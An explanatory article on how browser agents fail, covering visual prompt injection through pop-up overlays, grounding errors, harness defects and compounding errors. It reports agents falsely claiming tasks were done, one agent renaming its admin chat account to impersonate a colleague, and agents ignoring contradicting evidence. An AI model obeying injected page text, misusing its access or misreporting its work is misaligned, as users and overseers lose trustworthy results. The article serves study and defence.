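# How Browser Agents Fail: Visual Prompt Injection, Compounding Errors and Run-to-Run Variance

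## How a browser agent sees a page and acts on it

A browser agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on websites for a user. The user writes a request in ordinary language, such as to renew a library loan or compare two insurance quotes, and the agent opens pages, reads them, clicks, types and reports back. It runs on a multimodal language model, which takes in images as well as text. Several large AI companies sell such models. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch page for one of them, lists filling out online forms and updating customer records as typical uses.

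In older web automation, a programmer wrote a script specifying which buttons to press and in what order, and the script broke when the site changed. A browser agent chooses each click based on what is on the page at that moment, so it can use sites that its developers never looked at. This flexibility also lets it fail in ways a script would not. It can misread the page, carry a small early mistake through to the end of a long task, or succeed at a request on one attempt and fail on the next. Text on a page can also make it pursue someone else's goal instead of the user's, which researchers call prompt injection.

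### One cycle of the loop

The model interacts with a website only through the software around it, known as the harness. The model and the harness take turns.

A cycle starts when the harness captures the page, usually as a screenshot of the part in view. The harness then combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, a record of what the agent has done so far, and the new screenshot into the model's input. The model produces a short piece of text that names an action, such as a click at a point 640 pixels across and 410 down, or some words to type into the selected field. The harness passes the action to the browser, which executes it. Whether or not the page changes, the harness takes another screenshot and the next cycle begins. The cycles continue until the model issues a stop action, usually with a message for the user, or the harness reaches its step limit. A run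 is one complete attempt, from first observation to stop.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, describe the choice at each step as a function of the task, the current observation and the previous actions. Writing g for the task, o for an observation and a for an action, that is

a_t = π(g, o_t, a_1, …, a_{t−1})

where π is the agent's rule for choosing and t counts the steps. The page itself appears nowhere on the right-hand side. The agent has only an observation of it, and the difference matters enough that Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, treat the whole process as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. In their version the computer is always in some definite state, the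 agent receives an observation such as a screenshot, and each action leads to a new state with a certain probability.

A website's page state is what is currently selected, filled in, open, loaded or submitted. A single screenshot shows only some of this. For example, a form that the site has already accepted can look exactly like one still waiting on a slow server. The outcome of an action is also probabilistic, because the same click can lead to different results on different days as stock sells out, pages load at different speeds and advertisements rotate.

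Harnesses differ in ways that affect results. Some let the model issue actions in batches instead of one at a time. On OSWorld 2.0, a set of long computer tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 49.3% with single actions and 54.8% with batches, both under a 500-step limit, according to Steel.dev, which keeps a public tracker of agent test results. Harnesses also differ in how they handle the record of past actions, which can grow too long for the model to take in at once. A common remedy is compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the record with a summary. OpenAI, writing about long coding sessions, acknowledges that each round of compaction can lose details.

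### What the agent can and cannot see

There are two main designs. A screenshot-only agent receives an image of the screen and nothing else about the page, and it clicks by giving coordinates. A hybrid agent receives the image plus a numbered list of page elements, and clicks by giving a number. (Many papers, Zhang and colleagues' among them, call the first a computer-use agent or CUA and the second a browser-use agent or BUA.)

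The list comes from the DOM, the browser's internal tree of everything on the page. The DOM holds each button, link and text field, along with details that do not show on screen. A harness passes only some of this to the model. In the version that Zhang and colleagues test, each entry has an index, a role and a label, so the model might receive a screenshot along with an entry listing element 14 as a button labeled "Reserve".

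With that list, the model can press the button by answering "14". Without it, the model has to find the button in the image and give a point inside its edges. Matching an intended target to the right place or element is called grounding, and models have become much better at it. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating targets in still screenshots, OpenAI reports 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra, against 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

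A screenshot shows only the visible part of the page, so the agent cannot see a cancellation policy at the bottom until it scrolls there. The screenshot also leaves out the contents of closed menus and where links lead. A "Continue" button looks the same whether it opens the next page of a booking or downloads a file from an unknown server.

Element lists have a different gap, because they leave out anything a site draws inside an image, such as the seats on a seat map, the points on a chart or the price in a banner. The DOM has one entry for the image and none for what it shows. A hybrid agent can still see a free window seat in the screenshot, but the seat has no number that the agent can use to click it.

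The DOM contains link addresses, but whether a hybrid agent sees them depends on the harness. An index, a role and a label do not include an address, so a hybrid agent of the kind Zhang and colleagues describe can know as little about a button's destination as a screenshot-only one.

### An example: booking a hotel room

Suppose a user writes, "Book me a refundable room in Lisbon for the nights of 12 and 13 March, at most €150 a night including taxes." This is an ordinary task, and test designers use similar ones. For example, one public OSWorld 2.0 task has the agent select a particular suite on a mock booking site and stop before entering personal details. The Lisbon booking might go as follows, with each step taking a few cycles of the loop.

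1. The agent types "Lisbon" into the search form, opens the calendar and picks the dates. Say the click for check-in lands on 13 March instead of 12 March and the agent does not notice. Everything after this can go perfectly and the booking will still be wrong. This is how errors start to build up.

2. On the results page the agent narrows the choice. On one run it ticks the "free cancellation" filter. On another run, with the same request, it sorts by price and scrolls. Both routes can work, but the second leaves non-refundable rooms in the list, where a later slip can pick one. Differences of this sort are one way for the same task to succeed on Monday and fail on Tuesday.

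3. The agent compares prices. One hotel shows €142 in large type and, in small grey type underneath, "plus €19 taxes and charges". The real price is €161, which is over the limit. An agent that takes in only the large figure has misread the page.

4. It opens the page of another hotel, which offers the same room at two rates: €128 with no refund and €146 with free cancellation, taxes included in both. The cheaper one is a better price and the wrong answer.

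5. A box appears over the page. It has the title "Welcome back", an invitation to sign in for member prices, and a "Continue" button. The hotel site may have put it there. Or an attacker may have placed it through an advertising slot, with a button that leads to a fake sign-in page. In that case the box is a visual prompt injection, one that works through what the rendered page looks like.

6. The agent fills in the guest's name and card details, reviews the summary, presses "Book" and tells the user that the room is reserved. The summary shows a check-in date of 13 March. An agent that compares it with the original request can still repair the mistake from step 1. Once it has pressed the button, the repair means cancelling a real booking.

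The box in step 5 is modelled on a published attack. Zhang and colleagues laid pop-ups with this sort of everyday wording over screenshots of ten websites, Booking and Airbnb among them, and gave the agents harmless tasks to do there. In one of their examples the "Continue" button carries a link to a malware file, and the link appears only in the page's HTML. (They ran everything on local mock sites with harmless files.)

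The hotel booking is a short task. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on the live internet with 200 longer tasks, many from people's real browsing histories. Claude Opus 4.6 took 81 steps on average, counting single steps of the loop rather than the broader stages above.

### Why text on a page can act as an instruction

The pop-up in step 5 is only text in a box. It can work without breaking into the harness or altering the model because of how the harness assembles the model's input.

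A multimodal model receives the user's request and the screenshot as one input. It converts both into long series of numbers and computes its next action from all of them at once. The harness can mark which part came from the user and which from the page, and developers can train the model to give the user's words priority, but what the model learns can fail on cases unlike those in its training. SQL injection is a similar problem, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the form text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation, because they read the text and decide what to do about it in the same computation.

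Telling the agent to ignore all instructions on web pages would not solve this either. To book a room, it has to follow instructions such as "Select your dates to see prices" and "Enter the code we sent to your phone". It has to judge each time whether following the page's instructions serves the user's request. When a hotel site shows a sign-in box, the screenshot may not contain enough information to decide.

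### How capable current agents are

Agents built this way are now very good at short tasks and much less dependable on long ones. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% of a set of desktop tasks in a single August run, without an element list. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues note that agents already solve more OSWorld tasks than human baselines do. OSWorld 2.0 is far harder, with 108 tasks that mix mock websites with office software and take people a median of about 1.6 hours. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 72.6% of checkpoints on the subset of tasks that works offline, but the share of tasks finished completely is much lower. When Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark, ran Claude Opus 5, the model reached 68.3% of checkpoints and completed 31.4% of tasks, according to Steel.dev. Anthropic's figures for the newer Claude Fable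 5.1 are 77.9% and 41.7%, from a run with modified tasks and grading. For tasks purely on the live web, the best result that Jang and colleagues found in April 2026 was 44.5% fully completed, by Claude Opus 4.6, which several stronger models have since replaced. The newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, both date from November 2026, and Steel.dev's tracker had no OSWorld 2.0 score for either late that month. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3%. OpenAI puts GPT-6.2 Astra 5.2 points above that and 5.5 points above Fable 5.2, as reported in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

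## Misread pages, missed clicks and false reports of success

A browser agent acts on an observation of the page. Even without an attacker, that observation can be wrong, or the agent can misread it. For example, the hotel agent read "€142" but missed the taxes underneath. Researchers have documented many other cases, often in desktop and phone software, where agents run the same loop. Most involve one of five errors, and fixing one often doesn't help with the others.

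### Five ways to get a page wrong

An agent can misjudge the state of the screen, for example by treating a menu as open after it has closed. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to stream a video in the VLC media player. It opened the right dialog, missed the Play button, and carried on as if it had finished the task.

An agent can also act on something that isn't there. *HalluClear* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, trying to return to the previous screen of a phone app. It tried to use a back arrow in the bottom left corner, but the screen had no such arrow. Agents that choose screen elements from a numbered list do this too. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) records a phone agent that chose element 70 on a screen with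 66. Inventing a fact, such as a cancellation deadline that isn't on the page, is the same kind of error.

Attributing a real value to the wrong item is harder to spot, because everything the agent reports is on the page. In one of Choi and colleagues' examples, a spreadsheet agent that was supposed to fill in the "Total Earned" column put its formula under "Total Hours" instead. On the Lisbon hotel page, an agent would make a similar mistake if it paired the €128 price with the free cancellation that belongs to the €146 rate.

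A grounding error occurs when the agent picks the right target but clicks the wrong place. In one run from *MatToolBench* (2026), a test on materials-science software, the agent was trying to show two spectra side by side but kept clicking a similar-looking toolbar icon. Each misclick opened another data grid, and by step 40 there were 19. Grounding errors occurred in about 30% of the desktop runs that the testers inspected, and the agent recovered in half of those.

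An agent can also report success without evidence. Shao and colleagues found that the web agent gemini-browser reported saving a file when it had written nothing.

### How often agents misread the screen

Jin and colleagues built their taxonomy of eight hallucination types from the failures of three agents on public datasets. Four types concern perception: the overall state of the screen, whether an element exists, what an element looks like or does, and how elements relate. The other four concern reasoning: ignoring the instruction for the current step, contradicting the context, using faulty logic, and making up facts. Missed clicks fall under relations between elements, and there is no separate type for false reports of success.

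The taxonomy comes with a definition that separates a hallucination from bad luck. Write s for the information the agent has, π(a | s) for the probability that it chooses action a, and Q(s, a) for how well the task can be expected to go after a, if the agent then makes the best use of what it can see. With a\* as the best action available, a is a hallucination when

π(a | s) > π(a\* | s) and Q(s, a\*) − Q(s, a) > δ

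where δ is an allowance for small mistakes. In words, the agent preferred an action that was clearly worse than another it could have picked from the same information. If a "Continue" button leads to the wrong page and nothing in the screenshot gives this away, a screenshot-only agent that clicks it has not hallucinated. Nobody can compute Q for a real website, so Jin and colleagues use human experts who see only what the agent saw.

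To measure rates, they first labeled a set of agent errors by hand and tested seven general-purpose models as judges on it. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, gave labels that humans accepted 81.4% of the time. Three of the judges then marked the output of three agents on a pool of error-prone queries. Gemini 3 Flash found hallucinations in 57.5% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers, 54.5% of GUI-Owl-7B's and 41.3% of UI-TARS-1.5-7B's. These agents are small models and the queries were hard, so the rates are little guide to everyday use of a current product. The rates also varied by judge, with Seed-1.8 putting GUI-Owl-7B at 39.0%, 15.5 points lower than Gemini 3 Flash did.

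The general-purpose Qwen model most often got relations between elements wrong. UI-TARS, a model trained specifically to operate interfaces, read the screen better but more often failed to follow instructions. For example, when told to click on the first slide, it tried to open the settings.

Jin and colleagues then trained all three models on about 9,000 examples to describe the screen, relate it to the task, decide, and check the decision against the reasoning. Hallucination rates fell to between 21% and 25%. Ordinary fine-tuning accounted for more than half of the Qwen model's drop, lowering its rate from 57.5% to 39.2%. Adding the structured reasoning lowered it to 29.3%, and reinforcement learning to 25.0%. Reducing hallucinations did not always make clicks more accurate. On the ScreenSpot-Pro grounding test, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the same model's score from 22.6% to 17.3%, and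 only the reinforcement learning stage raised it above its starting point, to 31.3%.

Choi and colleagues looked at complete tasks instead of single answers. They ran GPT-5.4-mini as a screenshot-only agent on 316 OSWorld desktop tasks and on 50 tasks from WebForge, a browser benchmark. They also tested it on AgentNetBench, which uses recorded screens. A second model then labeled each failure with one or more of four modes:

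- *Cognitive failure* means misunderstanding the task or the next step. It includes stopping too early and assuming that a failed action worked.
- *Visual state misunderstanding* means misreading what is on screen.
- *Hidden operation blindness* means missing a command that sits in a closed menu or needs a keyboard shortcut.
- *Grounding error* means choosing the right target and missing it.

Hidden operations played a part in 67.1% of the desktop failures on OSWorld and 8.0% of the web failures on WebForge, while grounding errors played a part in 27.5% and 70.0%. Choi and colleagues attribute the difference to layout, since web pages show most of their controls openly but pack many small targets together. That is a reason not to apply desktop error rates to browsers. The WebForge figures are shaky, however, because they come from a small model that completed only one of the 50 tasks.

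The main experiment gave the agent visual memory in the form of screenshots from earlier runs on similar tasks. One version supplied full screenshots. Another, AGMem, supplied small crops around each past action, chosen to match the current subtask, and added examples of recovering from mistakes. The OSWorld results follow, with each failure mode given as a share of failures.

| | No memory | Full screenshots | AGMem |
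|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 18.3% | 20.4% | 27.2% |
| Cognitive failure | 82.6% | 75.0% | 67.1% |
| Visual state misunderstanding | 73.1% | 69.6% | 32.3% |
| Hidden operation blindness | 67.1% | 78.8% | 52.5% |
| Grounding error | 27.5% | 36.1% | 22.5% |

Full screenshots made the agent slightly better at working out where it was, but worse at finding hidden commands and hitting targets. Cropping alone barely changed visual state misunderstanding (68.3%), so most of AGMem's large improvement there came from better-chosen crops and the added recovery examples. None of these changes helped on the web benchmark, where all three versions completed 2.0% of tasks.

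### Errors that start in the harness

Some missed clicks that look like the model's errors are arithmetic mistakes in the harness. Model providers often shrink large screenshots before the model processes them. *GUI-Primitives* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026) reports that Anthropic's service reduced images to at most 1,568 pixels and OpenAI's to about 1,024 on the long side, without notice. The harness then has to scale the model's coordinates back up. Suppose a screenshot is 1,920 pixels wide, the model receives a version 1,568 wide, and it correctly locates a button 1,400 pixels from the left. On the real screen, that button is at 1,714, so a harness that clicks at 1,400 misses by 314 pixels. When Jahin and Parvez ran Claude Sonnet on ScreenSpot-Pro, 1,297 of its 1,581 answers needed this correction.

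Shao and colleagues made the most systematic study of such faults. They took 40 open-source agents (16 for the web, 17 for desktops and 7 for phones) in their versions of January 2026 and went through about 2,000 issue reports. For reports that developers had already closed, they checked the discussions and code fixes, which confirmed 56 defects. For those still open, they wrote 62 tasks and ran each one 20 times, which confirmed another 43. They then searched the other agents for the same mistakes and reproduced them where they could, which brought the total to 335 confirmed failures in 11 patterns. Several of the patterns give the model a false picture of the page:

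- *Wrong screen dimensions.* The desktop agent Clevrr-Computer always told the model that the screen was 1920 × 1080, whatever its real size.
- *Stale screenshots.* An agent called cua reported that a key press had succeeded before the operating system had finished drawing the result. The next screenshot still showed the old state.
- *Undetected dialogs and overlays.* Some harnesses go on describing the page underneath when a dialog covers it. UI-TARS-desktop had a related problem with its own transparent status window, which sat over WhatsApp's send button and took the click. The agent had typed the message but never sent it.
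- *Pages still loading.* Bytebot opened Firefox and moved on without checking that it had loaded.

In one case, the agent computer_use_ootb kept reopening a dropdown menu indefinitely because the menu closed whenever the agent took a screenshot.

A failure is the model's fault rather than the harness's if the model received a correct, current observation and the harness carried out the action the model chose. By this test, the VLC agent's missed Play button would count against the model, and the WhatsApp failure against the harness. Some cases involve both. In one, the model chose element 70 out of 66, which did not exist, but a simple range check in the harness would have caught the error.

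Of the 335 failures, 86.6% produced wrong results, and 119 did so without a crash or any other signal to stop. These defects are common across open-source agents, 90% of which had at least two types, but the counts don't measure how often a run fails because of them. Commercial harnesses may be better or worse. Shao and colleagues also wrote a program that scans an agent's source code for missing checks. In 20 further agents, it found 86 of 112 known defects and gave 64 warnings that matched no known defect. It was worse at finding defects that span several files.

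Models still often miss after their coordinates are corrected. In Jahin and Parvez's own test, models had to click an element identified by its position, such as the one to the left of a given button. Each of the 994 questions has a twin that reverses the relation. The best of 19 models, Claude Opus 4.7, got about 32% right. Most errors were clicks that landed on neither of the two candidate elements, which happened on 60–92% of items, depending on the model. When a click did land on a candidate, it was the right one 82–90% of the time for relations such as left and right or nearest and farthest, but only about as often as chance for "inside" versus "outside" and "visible" versus "hidden".

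### Zooming in and consulting the DOM

A common remedy for missed clicks is to have the model locate the target twice. The model first picks a point on the full screenshot. The harness then crops the area around that point, typically to half the screen's width and height, has the model pick again, and converts the new point back to full-screen coordinates. *GroundCascade* (Phoulady and Phoulady, 2026) tested this on ScreenSpot-Pro with Indeed-UI-32B, a specialist model, and accuracy rose from 73.7% to 82.7%. Zooming corrected 184 wrong clicks but spoiled 42 correct ones, because a crop can cut off the toolbar or panel that identifies the target. The gains were smaller on two other tests with other models, at 3.7 percentage points on UI-Vision and 1.2 on a cleaned-up version of OSWorld-G.

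Disagreement between the full-screen and zoomed answers is also a warning sign. The zoomed answer was wrong 9.8% of the time when the two were within 1% of the screen's width and height of each other, and 40.3% of the time when they were further apart. Phoulady and Phoulady's system consults a second model only in the doubtful cases, which raised accuracy to 85.3% with an average of 2.56 model calls per click. It can't detect when a model makes the same mistake twice, which accounts for about half of the remaining errors. GPT-6 Astra scores 92.7% on the same test, so there are fewer errors for zooming to correct.

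Zooming also helps only if the target exists. A model asked to click a back arrow will usually click somewhere even if the page has none, and a closer view of the wrong corner won't help. *AdaGround* (2026) adds a yes/no check of each proposed click, so the system can reject a click, cross out that spot and try again, or abstain. Its largest gains, 14.9 and 20.6 points, were on ScreenSpot-Pro. Zooming may make misattributed values more likely, since a crop that makes a price easier to read can leave out the hotel's name above it.

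The DOM can help with both problems. A hybrid agent that selects an element by number, such as "14", instead of giving coordinates can't miss by a few pixels. Jahin and Parvez tested the most favorable case by marking only the two candidate elements, and GPT-5's score rose from 30% to 87%. They treat this result as an upper limit because a real page may have hundreds of elements and the harness doesn't know which two matter.

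The harness can check the values a model reports against the structured data on the page. *WebTestPilot* (2026), a tool for testing websites, shows how this might work. It extracts the title, quantity and price of every item in a shopping cart before and after an action, then checks that the existing items are unchanged and that the subtotal has risen by exactly the price of what was added. This check would catch an agent that gave one product another's price, provided someone had first defined which fields to compare.

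There is less evidence on how much combining text and images helps in ordinary browsing. *See and Remember* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a page's text and uses the image only when the text scores too low on measures such as clarity and relevance. Its success rate on 680 questions about live websites was 0.65, against 0.49 for an earlier text-based agent. The new agent also had a record of visited pages and a separate counter, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the image.

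The DOM can also mislead. It may list a button that a dialog covers, and it omits a price shown inside an image. Shao and colleagues found that agents relying only on page structure failed most in planning, where the harness treated a DOM snapshot as proof of progress. Strict checks cause problems too. LaVague, a web agent, rejected a usable control because something covered its center point, although other parts were still clickable.

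### Checking that an action worked

A harness can catch a missed click by comparing the page before and after. Many agents do this by giving a model both screenshots and asking whether the action succeeded, but the model is often wrong. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents*, examined 223 failed OSWorld runs by GUI-Owl-32B and traced 61 of them to the model misjudging whether an action had succeeded. In 43 of those, it missed or misread what changed on the screen. In the other 18, it identified the change correctly but drew the wrong conclusion.

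Their method separates describing what changed on the screen from judging whether the action worked. Ordinary software compares the screenshots pixel by pixel and draws a box around each region that differs. A model then describes the changes and discards irrelevant ones, such as the clock moving on a minute. It is given the location of the click but not the intended action, so that the intention doesn't bias its description. The model receives the intended action only after this step, and then judges whether it worked.

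Across four models, this raised success by an average of 5.9 points on OSWorld and 5.0 on WindowsAgentArena, a set of Windows tasks. On the web-browsing tasks in WindowsAgentArena, three of the models gained between 11 and 13 points and the fourth gained 2. Tasks took 13–16% longer and used 15–18% more tokens, the units of text and image that a model processes. Agents took fewer steps, which partly offset the time and tokens spent on extra checking.

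The comparison has to allow for slow pages. A screenshot taken half a second after pressing "Book" may show no change because the click missed or because the server is still working. If the server is still working, pressing again could make a second booking. *EchoPath* (2026) therefore uses four verdicts (succeeded, progressed, pending and blocked), while most checks use two. The "pending" verdict lets the agent wait instead of repeating the action.

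A major limitation of a before-and-after check is that it only establishes that a click did what the agent intended, and the intention may be wrong. If the agent has matched the wrong price to a room, selecting that room will still pass the check. The damage from an uncorrected mistake depends on what the agent does next, which the next section covers.

### Requiring evidence before reporting completion

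Agents rarely report their own failures. In *VLAA-GUI* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026), an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 without a special safeguard wrongly declared 105 of 361 OSWorld tasks complete, which accounted for 95.5% of its failures. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user complaints about agents generally, 10.3% of the reports described an agent misstating what it had done, and another 3.2% described an agent misstating the state of its environment. One user found that an agent had failed to update one of the 15 files it claimed to have updated.

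Training may contribute to false reports of success. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that training rewards work that looks complete, so a model that admits to gaps may score lower than one that claims to have finished. The paper did not test this explanation. OpenAI similarly attributed false claims by its older model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

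Han and colleagues' safeguard has two parts. At the start, the agent turns the request into a list of conditions it can confirm on screen, which it then reviews at every step. When the agent proposes to stop, a separate call to the same model rereads the original request and looks for direct visual evidence of each condition. If anything is missing, the agent has to continue. In one example, the task was to turn a barely visible slide number red. The agent changed one template and declared success while the number was still gray. After the check rejected this, the agent found and changed a second template. The check rejected this too, because the agent had not saved the file.

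The overall effect was modest. Sonnet 4.6's false completions fell from 105 to 91, and its success rate rose from 68.8% to 71.7%. Even with the check, 91.9% of its failed tasks ended with a claim of success. Gemini 3 Flash's false completions fell from 102 to 100. Gemini did worse with the check than without it when limited to 50 steps (63.1% against 66.0%) but slightly better with 100, which suggests that the checking used up steps it needed. On WindowsAgentArena, the check raised success on office tasks from 11.6% to 32.6% within 50 steps but made no difference on web browsing, which stayed at 73.3%.

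The agent and the judge are the same model and look at the same screen, so they can misread it in the same way. Many conditions also don't show on screen, so the agent has to rely on a visible sign such as a confirmation message. Results that are almost right are a particular problem. In *AgentSynth*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) took successfully completed desktop tasks and slightly altered the outcomes, for example by saving a file under a nearly correct name. Their automated checker, built on older models, still accepted 12% of the altered results. A Lisbon hotel booking for 13 March instead of 12 March is a similar error, and its confirmation page looks normal.

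## How errors build up over many steps

The Lisbon agent's wrong check-in date was a single early mistake that could spoil the whole booking. A longer task gives the agent more chances to make such a mistake, but also more chances to notice it and go back. The net effect depends on how an error affects later steps and how often the agent repairs it.

### A first estimate

Suppose a task takes N steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task. If the steps are independent of each other, the task succeeds with probability

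p^N

An agent that is right 99% of the time per step completes a 10-step task about 90% of the time, but its chance drops below one half at 69 steps. Solving for the length gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

where H is the number of steps at which the success rate has fallen to s. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that small gains in accuracy matter more than they seem to. Going from 99% to 99.9% looks minor on a test of single steps, but it makes the longest feasible task about ten times longer.

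| Accuracy per step | Success on 50 steps | Longest task with at least a 50% chance | Longest task with at least a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 7.7% | 13 steps | 2 steps |
| 98% | 36.4% | 34 steps | 5 steps |
| 99% | 60.5% | 68 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.9% | 95.1% | 692 steps | 105 steps |

The formula assumes that the agent never corrects itself, which is too pessimistic. Let e be the error rate per step and r the share of errors that the agent notices and undoes. Only the remaining errors do harm, so the chance of success becomes

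(1 − e(1 − r))^N

An agent that makes errors on 2% of steps and never recovers from them has a 36% chance of completing a 50-step task, as the table shows. If it undoes four errors in five, the rate of uncorrected errors falls to 0.4% and its chance of success rises to 82%. Cutting the original error rate to a fifth would raise success by the same amount, but recovery takes extra steps.

Both versions still assume that all steps are equally hard and that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at the next. Sinha and colleagues offer the formula as an illustration and don't claim that real agents follow it.

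### Chains of API calls beat the estimate

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of how errors build up. Its agents use APIs, sending requests straight to another program and reading structured replies, rather than viewing and clicking on web pages. The researchers generated 13 simulated services, each with a storyline of up to 20 subtasks, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a sensor reading. They gave 19 models the subtasks individually and in chains, five times each.

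GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of subtasks when they were run singly. If subtasks failed independently, it would pass about 35% of 20-subtask chains (0.949 to the 20th power). It passed 72.7%, or 40 of 55 runs. The margin of error is wide (45.5% to 90.9%) because the runs covered only 11 services, but even its lower end is above the prediction. Across all 19 models, the predicted success rate was 41.4% and the observed rate 74.4% on the nine 20-subtask chains that at least one model could pass. That prediction used each model's own success rates within each service, so a mixture of strong and weak models can't explain the difference.

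Wan and colleagues give two likely reasons. One is how the chains are graded. An agent passes if it gets the last subtask right, along with any earlier results that later subtasks depend on, so it can skip or fail the rest. Successful runs on these 20-subtask chains made a median of 14 calls, fewer than one per subtask, so passing often took much less than 20 subtasks' worth of correct work. For comparison, the formula gives 72.7% for a chain of about six independent steps.

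The other reason is that successes cluster. A model that handles the early part of a service usually handles the later part too. Suppose an agent gets every step right on 19 runs out of 20 and every step wrong on the other. Its accuracy per step is 95%, and its success rate on 20-step tasks is also 95%, whereas the formula would predict 36%. Wan and colleagues didn't measure how much of their gap comes from clustering and how much from grading.

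The failures also clustered by type and by service. Of the 219 failed runs on the nine chains, 169 put the service into the correct final state and went wrong only in reporting the answer, for example by leaving out a required field. All but two of those 169 came from two services. Longer chains seem to have failed more often mainly because the agent was more likely to meet the one part it couldn't handle. If browsing works the same way, one awkward date picker may cause more failures than 30 routine clicks.

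### Combined web tasks fall short of it

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found a much steeper decline on web pages. The researchers started with tasks from WebArena, a set of mock websites, and kept only those that GPT-5-mini had completed in a baseline run. They then combined several into one request, such as finding customers' opinions of a brush and the totals of two past orders. The agents completed only 185 of 767 web runs (24.1%), although the formula predicts that an agent that can do each part should usually manage the whole. Success collapsed after only a few tasks were combined, earlier than it did for command-line or database tasks.

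Some of this decline may be a selection effect, because an agent may often fail a task it completed once. The agents were also weak by current standards. They are identified as GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet in the main text, but one chart's caption attributes the same results to two older models.

A language model then labeled the cause of each failure. It attributed 74.9% of the web failures to planning errors, 11.3% to changes or faults in the environment, and 6.2% to memory limits. It attributed none to errors that accumulate through the agent's history, although the researchers had a category for them. This is weak evidence that errors did not accumulate. The paper describes web runs in which they did, and a model that looks for the first bad decision will probably label it a planning error even if the agent's later mistakes followed from it.

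### Why one error leads to another

One error most often leads to another through a false entry in the agent's record of the task. After the hotel agent clicks on the calendar, its history records that it selected the dates. It has little reason to open the calendar again, so it compares prices for the wrong nights. If the harness later compacts the history, the summary may contain only "dates selected", without the screenshot that showed 13 March.

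*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for Alex to reply.

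The same study, from November 2026, traced errors through 95 failed runs, most of them by teams of agents answering research questions. The error that caused the failure typically entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and took a median of another 67% of the run's length to show up in the outcome. In 68 of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the end. The agents acted on that evidence in only seven of these runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. For example, one agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

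These figures come from annotations by Claude. A separate instance read each run, and no human repeated the work. Eighty-eight of the runs already had human labels marking the decisive mistake, and the step where Claude said the error began was within one step of the human label 59% of the time. Where they differed, Claude usually placed the error earlier, often because the wrong assumption was already in the plan before an agent acted on it.

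Agents also repeat actions that have already failed. In one of Wang, Bai and colleagues' web runs, the agent got a browser error when it tried to open a homepage. It described the error correctly, then tried the same address twice more. In another run, on a mock shop, the agent had to report the total of a cancelled order. It kept leaving the order page for the Video Games section. Even after reading the correct total, $365.42, it decided to visit Video Games again before reporting it, and it reached its 60-step limit without giving the answer. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes the same weakness in desktop agents, which may notice a problem without changing their plan.

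A model's earlier mistakes can make it more likely to make new ones, even when the new step doesn't depend on them. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a deliberately simple task. The model has a list of words, each with a number attached. Each turn, it receives one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Qwen3-32B, the best of the open models they tried, was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns the chance that it had made no mistakes was below one half.

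They then replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, so an earlier wrong total did not count against it. Accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Very large models were nearly perfect when the history had no errors, but errors in it lowered their accuracy too. Instructing models to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem, but removing the earlier turns from their input helped.

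Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every previous answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models' training rewards correct results over continuing a pattern, or that removing earlier reasoning from the input helps. Leading browser agents now run on reasoning models, so the effect may be smaller for them than for the other models in 2025. But reasoning doesn't undo a wrong date on the page. Sinha and colleagues' task also has no screenshots and only one right answer per turn.

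Finally, errors usually get harder to fix the longer they go unnoticed, because some actions are hard to undo. While the hotel agent is still on the search page, it can correct the date with a click or two. After it has chosen a room, it has to search again, because the room may be unavailable or too expensive on the right nights. Once the booking has gone through, there may also be a cancellation fee.

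### Running out of steps

Not every failure on a long task comes from an error. The N in the formula is the number of steps a task requires, which *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines as a property of the task, not of the agent. The harness limits the steps an agent actually takes, including detours and repairs, so a slow agent can reach the limit before it finishes.

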